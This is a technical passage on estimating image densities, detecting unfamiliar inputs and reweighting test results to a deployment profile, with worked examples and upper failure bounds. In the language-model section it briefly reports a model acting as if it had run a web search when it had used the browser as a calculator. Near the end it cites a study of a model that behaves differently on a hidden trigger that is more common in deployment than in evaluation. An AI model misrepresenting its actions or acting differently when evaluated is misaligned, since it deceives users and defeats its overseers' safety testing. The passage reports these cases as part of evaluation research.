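Some generative models give a density for a full image without discarding anything. A normalizing flow is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, $z = f(x)$, and can be run backwards. Training adjusts it so that the lists for real images follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal. The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

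$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict each pixel from the previous ones, also give an exact likelihood, while a VAE gives a lower bound on it. All of these models rely on the network's structure suiting the data well enough to make up for the missing observations.

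The standard test of such a model is its average likelihood on images held out from training, reported in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. This average reflects little of how the model handles rare images, and it does not measure how the model handles images from other sources. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension, while CIFAR-10's test images scored 3.464. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, that gap corresponds to a density about $10^{994}$ times higher for the unfamiliar pictures. PixelCNN and VAEs also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

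Part of the explanation is that a distribution's samples may lie far from its densest point. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, where its density is about $10^{667}$ times that at a typical sample, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a test that flags images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

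Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, made the cause more precise. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar images, $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones and $p_\theta$ the model's density. Then

$$E_P[\log p_\theta] - E_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q \| p_\theta) - D_{KL}(P \| p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ is the entropy, which is higher for more varied and detailed images. A perfect model has $D_{KL}(P \| p_\theta) = 0$, but the left side can still be negative if the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, and house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals. Better training therefore may not remove the effect.

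Researchers have since proposed many corrections. Kim and Yoon (2026) compared several of them on the same flow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against faces | Digits against clothing |
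|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Corrected for image complexity | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Typicality (entropy-based) | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Similarity to stored familiar images | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three corrections help with house numbers but score below chance on one of the other pairs. Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each image, with more noise for images that are less similar to stored familiar ones, as measured by a pretrained network. It then computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. The method scores 0.98 or higher on all three pairs. It does equally well when the flow receives only the noise, so nearly all the useful information here comes from the similarity measure. The method therefore detects unfamiliar images well, but it does not provide the density that an operational profile requires.

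A model can assign higher densities to simple images than to complex ones and still be correct. The probability of a kind of image is its density multiplied by the volume it occupies, and a simple kind can have a huge density in a tiny volume. Weighting each image by its density causes trouble because it treats all volumes as equal. Among 50,000 ImageNet test images, Guth and colleagues found densities that differ by a factor of up to $10^{14,000}$. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities and dense textures had the lowest. With weights like these, one picture of an object on a white background could outweigh all the textured scenes in a test set.

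### How accurate an image density can be

The same work includes an unusually direct check of a density model on photographs. Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the log density of an image, using copies with different amounts of added noise. One training objective matches how the density changes with the pixels, and a second matches how it changes with the noise level. They split the images into two halves, trained a separate model on $N$ images from each half, and compared the log densities the two models assigned to the same images. These differed greatly when $N$ was small and were nearly identical at $N = 100{,}000$, although the models needed more data to agree on the high-density images.

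This agreement shows that the choice of training images hardly affects the result, and it took far less data than the cell counts would suggest. It does not show that the values are right, since two models with the same design can share the same bias. Measuring that bias requires the true density, which nobody knows for photographs. The method did recover the density of an artificial distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where the true density was known, but matching only how the density changes with the pixels did not.

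For real images, the remaining evidence is the average likelihood. Their model scored 3.36 bits per dimension, and the earlier models they list scored between 2.99 and 3.81. They warn that differences in preparing the images and in computing the figure can each shift it by half a bit or more. For a 64 × 64 colour image, half a bit per dimension changes the density by a factor of about $10^{1,850}$. At that level of accuracy, the estimates cannot support a reliability claim based on the absolute density of single images.

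### Estimating only the ratio of two densities

Many uses of a profile need only the importance weight $w(x)$, which says how much more frequent an input is in use than in the test data. An engineer can estimate it without estimating either density. The method is to mix $n_{\text{test}}$ test images with $n_{\text{use}}$ images from deployment and train a classifier to tell which set each image came from. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

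$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{use}}} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

Suppose 400 of 10,000 test images and 400 of 2,000 deployment images show night scenes. A classifier that can only distinguish day from night should give every night scene $c = 0.5$, since half of the night scenes in the combined data come from each set. The weight is the ratio of the set sizes, $10{,}000/2{,}000 = 5$, multiplied by the odds, $c/(1-c) = 1$, which gives 5. This is correct because night scenes make up 4% of the test images and 20% of the deployment images.

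Estimating the ratio of the two densities needs no labels for what the images show. It can also be easier than estimating each density. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) points out that two densities can both be complicated while their ratio is simple. Edges, textures and shapes that are equally common in both sets cancel out. The paper treats whether estimating ratios is better in general as an open question. The estimated ratios can then serve as weights to correct a measured error rate for the deployment profile.

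The formula is exact only for an ideal classifier. A real classifier has to give accurate probabilities, and small errors matter most when $c$ is near 1. With equal numbers of images, $c = 0.99$ gives a weight of 99 and $c = 0.995$ gives 199. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) avoids such extremes by dividing by the average of the two densities. The resulting ratio cannot exceed 2, and for samples of equal size it is $2c(x)$. This makes it a stable way to show where two image sets differ, but converting it back into an importance weight brings back the instability.

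The two distributions must also overlap. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses a standard hard case in which two normal distributions with unit variance have means that differ by 4 in every dimension. The ideal classifier misclassifies about 2.3% of points in one dimension, 3 in 100,000 in four dimensions, and about 1 in 10 billion in ten. A sample of ordinary size then contains no points from the region where the distributions meet, so a classifier can separate the sets perfectly and still get the ratio wrong by a huge factor. Newer methods insert intermediate distributions between the two, but in synthetic tests in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), the mean squared error of one such method still rose from 0.02 to 3.31 as the separation, measured by mutual information, grew from 10 to 40.

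With images, a trivial difference can cause this separation. If the deployed cameras compress their pictures slightly more than the test cameras did, a strong classifier may detect the compression and push $c$ close to 0 or 1 everywhere. The weights would then be useless even if compression had no effect on failures. Running the classifier on compressed codes removes some of these differences, but each weight is then an average over all images that share a code. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) defined the shift by the ratio of cats to dogs and took the weights from that ratio rather than from pixels, which amounts to going back to condition classes.

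Researchers measure the error of an estimated ratio $\hat{w}$ by averaging the squared difference between its logarithm and that of the true ratio at points from both samples, as in *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025). These tests mostly use synthetic data because the true ratio must be known. An engineer can also create a known ratio with real images by keeping all the night scenes but only a random quarter of the day scenes in a test set. The true weight of a night scene relative to a day scene is then 4, and the classifier should recover it.

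*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists several partial checks for when the true ratio is unknown. One is calibration, which means about 80% of the images with $c$ near 0.8 should come from deployment. Another is closure, which means the weighted test images should match the deployment images, for example in brightness or in the share of night scenes. A third is to train several classifiers and see whether their weights agree.

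### Bias in the collected data

All of these methods estimate the distribution of the images that someone kept. If an image $x$ that occurs in operation has probability $s(x)$ of being kept, the collected data have a density proportional to $\mathrm{Op}(x)\,s(x)$. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the estimate of that product more precise. If $s(x)$ is known and above zero, weighting each image by $1/s(x)$ recovers the operational profile $\mathrm{Op}(x)$.

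Developers normally balance training sets so that the model does well on every category, especially when they do not yet know how people will use it (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*). CIFAR-10 has exactly 6,000 images of each of its ten classes, so a profile estimated from it will give frogs and cars the same probability, whatever their frequencies in operation. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent operation, but concede that this assumption often fails for the same reason. They suggest building a separate operational dataset from records of earlier products, expert knowledge and simulation, which is manageable because the images need no labels.

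Simulated images introduce their own bias. Xu and colleagues compared real and generated images of digits and faces and found that even generators with realistic and varied output concentrated on certain regions of the real distribution.

Logs kept after incidents distort frequencies much more. Suppose one scene in 10,000 leads to hard braking, and a car saves every such scene but only one in 1,000 of the others. Hard braking then makes up about 9% of the log, roughly 900 times its true share. Weighting each saved ordinary scene by 1,000 corrects this. If the car saves only incidents, $s(x)$ is zero for normal driving and no weighting can recover the profile. The trigger may also depend on the component under assessment. A car that brakes hard when it detects a pedestrian will log the scene, but one that misses the pedestrian and drives past may leave no record, so the log can omit the most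 important failures.

Records of language model use have similar gaps. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that they may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and that the recorded feedback may be selective.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that test sets have little statistical foundation. Most image datasets are quota samples, whose makers fix a number of images for each class and fill it from search engines or convenient photographs. Estimates from such a sample are valid only if, among other conditions, selection within each class is close to random. However, search results favour popular pictures, and photographers centre their subjects and prefer good light. Controlling for more factors still leaves the uncontrolled ones biased, so Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluation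 focus on how a model reaches its decisions.

That conclusion is convincing for pictures gathered from the web, but too strong for a component with its own camera. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if the images change little from year to year. A vehicle fleet can collect a similar sample by saving frames at random times, whatever the component is doing. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers, so the vast number of possible images is not an obstacle. With 10,000 independent random frames, the estimated share of any condition is within about one percentage point of the truth at 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to the routes, seasons and cameras of that fleet, and a condition that occurs once in a million frames will probably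 not appear in the sample.

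## Reweighting test results to the deployment profile

An engineer with an estimate of the deployment profile can correct a measured error rate without running new tests. For example, a pedestrian detector is tested on 10,000 independent images, 10% of them night scenes. A delivery company then installs it in vans that work around the clock, so half of the images in use are night scenes.

| Condition | Test images | Failures | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share in use | Weight |
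|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 90% | 50% | 0.556 |
| Night | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The test error is 38 in 10,000, or 0.38%. To get the rate in use, the engineer keeps the failure rate of each class and changes the proportions:

$$0.5 \times 0.2\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 1.1\%$$

The detector will therefore fail almost three times as often in the vans as it did in the tests.

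The same calculation works with a weight on each test result. If class $i$ has a share $t_i$ of the tests and $p_i$ of the inputs in use, its weight is $w_i = p_i/t_i$. A day failure counts as 0.556 of a failure and a night failure as 5, which gives $(18 \times 0.556 + 20 \times 5)/10{,}000 = 1.1\%$. In this form, the method no longer needs classes, because every input can have its own importance weight $w(x)$, estimated with a classifier that tells test images from deployment images:

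$$\lambda_{\text{use}} = \sum_x I(x)\,p_{\text{use}}(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,w(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w(x_j)\,I(x_j)$$

The second step only rewrites $p_{\text{use}}$ as $w$ times $p_{\text{test}}$. The last step replaces the average over the test distribution with the average over the $N$ tests actually run. Many engineers divide by the sum of the weights instead of $N$, which cancels any error in the weights' overall scale.

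### Two conditions for the corrected rate

The first condition is that the component fails on each class as often in use as it did in the tests. Suppose all the night tests took place on lit streets, but a third of the vans' night images show unlit roads, where the detector fails 5% of the time. The night failure rate in use is then 3% and the overall rate is 1.6%, but the reweighted estimate is still 1.1%. Weighting single inputs instead of classes requires only that the same input has the same chance of failure in the tests and in use. Concept shift violates even this weaker condition, as does a test rig that runs the component differently from the real system.

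The second condition is that the tests include every kind of input that has some probability in use. If the testers had taken no night images, the formula would still return a number. With 10,000 day images and 20 failures, it gives 0.1% when the engineer divides by $N$ and 0.2% when dividing by the sum of the weights. The true rate could be anything from 0.1% to 50.1%, since nobody knows how often the detector fails at night. The average weight should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this discrepancy, so the average is worth checking first. The engineer needs either new tests or a worst-case bound to say anything about the untested half.

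### The price of large weights

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few results now count for a lot. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{27{,}778} = 3{,}600$$

So 10,000 tests from the wrong profile give about as much information as 3,600 from the right one. Even that figure is too high for the vans, because the formula uses only the weights, and the night images have both the largest weights and the most failures. The 1.1% estimate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, the same as a random sample of about 2,200 images from the vans would give. A 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

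*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which is about using language models in place of consumer panels, gives rules of thumb for the ratio $n_{\text{eff}}/N$. Above 10% the overlap is adequate, from 1% to 10% reweighting is possible but noisy, and below 1% the analyst should give up on reweighting. The vans' ratio of 36% is well above the 10% threshold. For a safety claim, though, the number of effective tests matters more than the ratio. With 10,000 tests, a ratio of 10% would leave 1,000 effective tests, and even 1,000 tests without a failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

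Weights on single images can vary far more than these. If one image has an estimated weight of 2,000 and happens to fail, it alone adds 20 percentage points to the error rate. Engineers often respond by clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap $M$ with $M$. The expected error rate then falls by

$$E_{\text{test}}\left[\max(w(x)-M,\,0)\,I(x)\right]$$

This amount is never negative, so when the engineer divides by $N$, clipping can lower the estimated failure rate but never raise it. With a cap of 3, the vans' estimated failure rate drops from 1.1% to 0.7%. The standard error also falls, from 0.22 to 0.13 percentage points, but this reduction is much smaller than the bias of 0.4 points that clipping introduces. A cautious assessor could assume that every input fails in the part of the profile that clipping removed. That part is 20% of the images in use, so the estimate would become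 20.7%, which is conservative but too high to be useful. Clipping makes sense for comparing two versions of a model, but for a safety claim it is better to collect more night images.

### Label shift and the confusion matrix

All of this assumes that the share of night images in use is known. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate such shares from a classifier's outputs. Their motivating example is a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months it flags about that share, but in January it flags 5%. The clinic wants to know how many patients actually have pneumonia but has no new diagnoses to check against.

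Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of labelled test inputs that the classifier puts in class $i$ and that truly belong to class $j$. This table is the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of inputs in use that it puts in class $i$. If inputs within each class look the same as before, then $\mu = Cw$, where $w_j$ is the weight of class $j$, and so

$$\hat{w} = \hat{C}^{-1}\hat{\mu}$$

Suppose the vans do not record the time of day, and the engineer sorts their images with a day-or-night classifier. In tests it recognises 90% of night images and mistakes 2% of day images for night. It labels 46% of the vans' images as night. With two classes, the formula reduces to

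$$p_{\text{night}} = \frac{0.46 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.5$$

The classes can also be the component's own outputs, and the matrix then gives the new error rate too. If Wiesbrock's pet classifier labels 60.7% of German pictures as cats, the formula recovers the true share of cats (57.1%) and the classifier's accuracy (90.7%) without any labelled pictures from Germany.

Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions: the inputs within each class have the same distribution in use as in the tests, every class that occurs in use also occurs in the tests, and the matrix has an inverse. The first is the hardest to check. If the vans' nights have more street lighting, the classifier may recognise only 70% of the night images. It would then label 36% of all images as night, and the formula would return a night share of 39%. The estimated failure rate would be 0.9% instead of 1.1%, and nothing in the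 calculation would show the error.

The third assumption fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, and the estimate becomes very noisy well before that point. In the two-class formula, the denominator is 0.88, so an error of one percentage point in the 46% hardly grows. With a denominator of 0.1, it would grow tenfold. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound, but it applies only if the number of labelled inputs $n$ exceeds $80\ln(n)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ is no larger than the share of the rarest class, so with 10% night images the bound requires more than 90,000 labelled inputs. The bound shows that the problem gets harder as $\sigma$ shrinks, but it cannot certify the weights in an example of this size.

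*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes three other ways to estimate the weights. The first, which Lipton and colleagues also suggest, uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its final answers. This helps if the classifier almost never answers "night" but gives "night" a higher probability for night images than for others. The second adds a penalty for weights far from 1. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards no change, which would again make the vans' failure rate look too low. The third, which is older than Lipton and colleagues' method, finds the class shares that make the predicted probabilities best fit the new inputs. It rescales each prediction by the current estimate of the shares, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats. It treats the predictions as true probabilities, so an overconfident classifier will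 distort the estimate.

### Choosing which images to label

Weighting adjusts the results from a test set that already exists. Before testing, engineers can often collect a large random set of images from operation cheaply, but labelling them accounts for most of the cost. Dong and colleagues reviewed the field and found only two methods that tested learned components against an operational profile, both of which were ways of choosing which images to label.

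The classical approach is stratified selection, which fixes the number of labels $n_i$ for each class in advance. For a given total, the estimate is most precise under Neyman allocation:

$$n_i \propto p_i\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$$

For the vans, this puts 76% of the labels at night. About 1,700 labels would then match the precision of the original 10,000 tests, compared with 2,200 for a simple random sample from the vans. Most of the reduction comes from sampling the right profile, and the allocation cuts the number by another 22%. But the rule requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so engineers have to guess them from a pilot sample or from a substitute such as the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

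Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, plan tests for cars that have not failed yet. If the cars have passed $t_i$ tests in class $i$, they estimate the failure probability in that class as $1/(2+t_i)$. When the cars move to a new city, they update the class probabilities $p_i$ and add tests in the classes where more testing most reduces the overall failure estimate, $\sum p_i/(2+t_i)$. If all 10,000 detector tests had passed, moving from 10% to 50% night would raise this estimate from 2.0 to 5.5 failures in 10,000. About 2,500 more night tests without a failure would bring it back to 2.0.

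These designs target the average over all classes. A separate guarantee for each class requires many more labelled examples. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, consider a system with a true error rate of 5% that must be shown to have a rate below 10%. An 80% chance of success requires 179 labelled examples if there is one group, and 450 in each group if there are fifty. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

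Li, Cao and Ma (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, choose images that together resemble the whole collection, as measured by activity in the network's last hidden layer. Their algorithm starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time, picking the group that most improves the match. In their experiments, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

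A sample that resembles operation contains few failures if the network is good, which leaves the developers little to learn from. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, therefore look for failures on purpose and correct for having done so. Their method, DeepEST, picks the first image at random. After that, it favours suspicious images 80% of the time, meaning those with low confidence or far from the training data, and picks at random otherwise. At step $k$ it records the probability $\pi_k$ with which it chose the image and computes

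$$\hat{\lambda}_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{failures found so far} + \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the collection and $y_k$ is 1 if the new image fails. On average, the second term equals the number of failures among the images not yet chosen, so each step's estimate is unbiased. The final estimate is the average of these estimates over all steps.

With 200 labels, the version based on confidence found 65 failures of a digit classifier, about half of all that existed, while Li and colleagues' method found 2. The relative gain was smaller on a harder set with 100 classes, where the confidence version found 131 failures and Li and colleagues' method found 56. The most precise version combined confidence with distance from the training data. On three of the five networks, it was 17, 8 and 3 times as precise as random sampling, which would have needed that many times as many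 labels to match it. On the other two, it was 0.5 and 0.7 times as precise, a difference that could be due to chance with 30 repetitions.

DeepEST's weak point is confident mistakes, which look safe. Suppose the collection has 10,000 images and DeepEST can reach one such mistake only through its random picks. Then $\pi_k$ is about 1 in 50,000, and finding that image among 200 labels adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but it can be far off in a single campaign. When no such image turns up, it is usually a little too optimistic.

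Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, later compared eight designs on 11 networks. Most estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling. DeepEST and a two-stage design did worse, partly because of such outliers, and Li and colleagues' method showed no general advantage. Testers therefore can't rely on the halving of labels when they plan a budget. The advantage in the number of failures found did hold up. Drawing images with a probability $\pi_i$ that rises as confidence falls found 70 failures in 200 digits, against 15 for random sampling, and the accuracy estimate was about as good. The correction weights each result by $(1/N)/\pi_i$, an importance weight that the tester knows exactly. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison on language models that write code.

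Newer work also makes use of cheap predictions. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines weighted sampling with a guess $g(x)$ at the outcome for every input in the collection. In its simplest form, such an estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left(y_j - g(x_j)\right)$$

The $n$ labels are used only to correct the guesses, so using better guesses reduces the noise, but the result is unbiased even if the guesses are bad. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use a related correction, with scores from another language model as the main guesses. On eight benchmarks, it cut the squared error of accuracy estimates by a factor of 5.5 compared with using the labels alone. They also derive a deployment-weighted version for known, bounded weights, but did not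 test it.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) measures success by how closely its estimate matches the error on a fixed pool of questions. If that pool is a public benchmark, even a precise estimate needs deployment weights before it can be used to predict error in deployment.

### Deployment weighting for language models

Most language-model benchmarks average over whatever questions their makers collected. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers also publish a score weighted by how often each kind of request occurs in a few typical settings. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shows how much reweighting can change a result. It tests models on finding illicit payments, using a subset that keeps every illicit case but only a small part of the rest. On this subset, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, had a precision of 33%, meaning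 that a third of the payments it flagged were illicit. In the full data only 0.12% of payments are illicit, and after reweighting, the model's precision rounded to the same 0.12%, slightly worse than flagging every payment. The ranking of the models also changed, although the differences between them are too noisy to say which is best.

Companies with their own traffic can sample from it directly. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that matches a company's requests by subject, number of tools, stage of the dialogue and number of steps. Its makers then dropped about 28% of the sampled examples because annotators could not agree on the answers or a program could not check them. If the model does worse on the dropped requests, the score is too high, and reweighting the rest cannot reveal the error.

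The most thorough test so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the rates of rule-breaking replies with those after release. Predictions based on recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44, so the profile closer to deployment gave better predictions.

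The largest error involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The profile had little to do with this error. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversations were similar enough, but the model behaved differently on them, so the first of the two conditions failed.

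The second problem is that a sample can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and correcting for this with weights, much as Guerriero and colleagues do for images. That works only if the old traffic contains such conversations. If a new model comes with a new tool, the old traffic has no conversations that use the tool, so there is nothing to reweight.

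## Upper bounds when the test and operational profiles differ

If a component passes every test, its reweighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights are, even if the tests hardly covered a condition that is common in use. The assessor then needs an upper confidence bound that accounts for the difference between the test and operational profiles. Bishop and Povyakalo derived one for nuclear protection systems, and it applies to any component whose inputs fall into condition classes.

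### Deriving the bound

Suppose testers run $n_i$ independent tests in class $i$ and see no failures. If the component fails on a share $q_i$ of the inputs in each class, the probability of such a clean record is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i)^{n_i}$$

The assessor picks $\alpha$, say 0.05, and keeps every list of failure probabilities $(q_1, \dots, q_m)$ for which this product is at least $\alpha$. These lists form the confidence region. The upper bound is the highest value of $\sum p_i q_i$ in the region, where $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in use. The bound can fail only if the true list lies outside the region, in which case the component had less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

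The exact maximum has no simple formula, because with $m$ classes there are $2^m - 1$ candidate solutions. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$ with $e^{-q_i n_i}$, which is never smaller. This can only enlarge the region, so it can only raise the bound. After taking logarithms, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$$

The right side works like a budget, about 3 at 95% confidence. Raising $q_i$ by a small amount costs $n_i$ times that amount and adds $p_i$ times that amount to the failure probability in use. The worst case spends the budget first on the class with the largest $p_i/n_i$, which has the fewest tests for its share of use. If that class has at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests (three at 95% confidence, five at 99%), the budget runs out before its $q_i$ reaches 1, and nothing is left for the other classes. The result is

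$$\lambda \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha)$$

With fewer tests in that class, the formula is still safe but too pessimistic, and the assessor can get a lower bound by filling several classes in turn. A class with no tests can be filled completely, because no test result limits its failure probability. Suppose the pedestrian detector in the delivery vans had passed 10,000 day tests but had never been tested on night images. Half of the vans' images are night scenes, so the bound would be 0.5 for the night plus 0.00015 for the day.

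### Relevant tests

If the profiles match, every $p_i/n_i$ equals $1/N$ and the formula reduces to the usual bound, $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. Otherwise the bound is larger by the scale factor

$$S = \max_i \frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i = n_i/N$ is the share of the tests in class $i$. The factor is the same at every confidence level. It amounts to a loss of tests, since the bound equals that of a matched campaign with only $N/S$ tests. All the tests in the worst class count towards this number, but in the other classes only as many count as fit the new profile. Other researchers had suggested in 1992 that testers discard results that do not fit a new profile, but without a formal justification, which this bound provides.

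Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which a system has passed 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the operational profile matches the test profile, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.001. They then shift 0.1 of the operational profile's probability from the most common class to the rarest.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in use | Ratio | Relevant tests |
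|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 | 6 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 23.5 |

The exponential approximation now gives a bound of 0.051, which is 51 times higher and the same as about 59 tests from the operational profile would give. The exact maximum is 0.040, reached by a system that fails on 39% of the demands in class 3 and never fails in the other four classes. Such a system has a 5% chance of passing the six tests in class 3. The approximation is 27% too high here because class 3 has only six tests. When the profiles match, it is off by less than 0.1%.

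An older formula by Ehrenberger, $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum p_i^2/n_i$, gives only 0.006 for the same case. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$.) Even 0.006 is too low for a 95% confidence bound. A system that fails on 10% of the demands in class 3 and on no others has a failure probability of 0.010, but it would pass all 3,000 tests 53% of the time, and a valid bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time.

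### Padding the test plan

Since the bound depends on the worst class, a few more tests in that class can lower it greatly. If a class's share might exceed its expected value by $\Delta p$, Bishop and Povyakalo recommend $N\Delta p$ extra tests in that class. For class 3 this means 300 more tests, which bring the bound for the new profile back to 0.001.

An assessor may know that one class could gain 0.1, but not which one. After class 3 is padded, the worst case is a gain in class 1, which would then make up 17.8% of use but have only 234 tests, giving a bound of 0.0023. Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.0022, but their text gives a 2.3-fold increase, which matches 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes makes the campaign 50% longer and guarantees the original bound of 0.001 whichever class gains.

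Setting a minimum number of tests per class takes fewer tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that five tests in each of 50 very rare classes would add at most 250 to a campaign of 4,600. The bound then holds only while each of those classes stays below 5 in 4,600 demands, or about 0.1% of use. If the assessor knows only that no class exceeds a share $p_{\max}$ of use, every class needs $p_{\max}\ln(1/\alpha)/q_t$ tests to support a target $q_t$ at confidence $1-\alpha$. With five classes, none above 50%, a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 7,500 tests in total.

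### Bounds that need no failure rates by class

Sometimes the assessor has one overall error rate and a measure of how far apart the two profiles are. If that measure is the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, it limits the change in the probability of any event, including "the component fails". Provided that the component fails on the same inputs in both settings,

$$\lambda_{\text{use}} \le \lambda_{\text{test}} + D_{TV}$$

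If the distance between the two profiles is 0.05, a failure rate of 0.001 in testing can become 0.051 in operation when the extra 5% of inputs all fall where the component fails. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies a case like this, where a model behaves differently on a hidden trigger that is more common in deployment than in evaluation.

The bound gets weaker if the engineer also uses the test data to set a threshold in the component. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a guarantee for this case, but the distances in it add up over all the examples used for tuning. If each distance is 0.05, they total 1 after 20 examples and the guarantee is empty.

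The other general bound uses the largest importance weight, $W$:

$$\lambda_{\text{use}} = \sum_x w(x)\,I(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x) \le W\lambda_{\text{test}}$$

$W$ multiplies the tested rate rather than adding to it, so a low rate stays low if $W$ is moderate. If no input is more than three times as frequent in use as in the tests, a tested rate of 0.001 becomes at most 0.003 in use. The scale factor $S$ is the same quantity calculated over classes. When both measures are known, the smaller of the two bounds applies.

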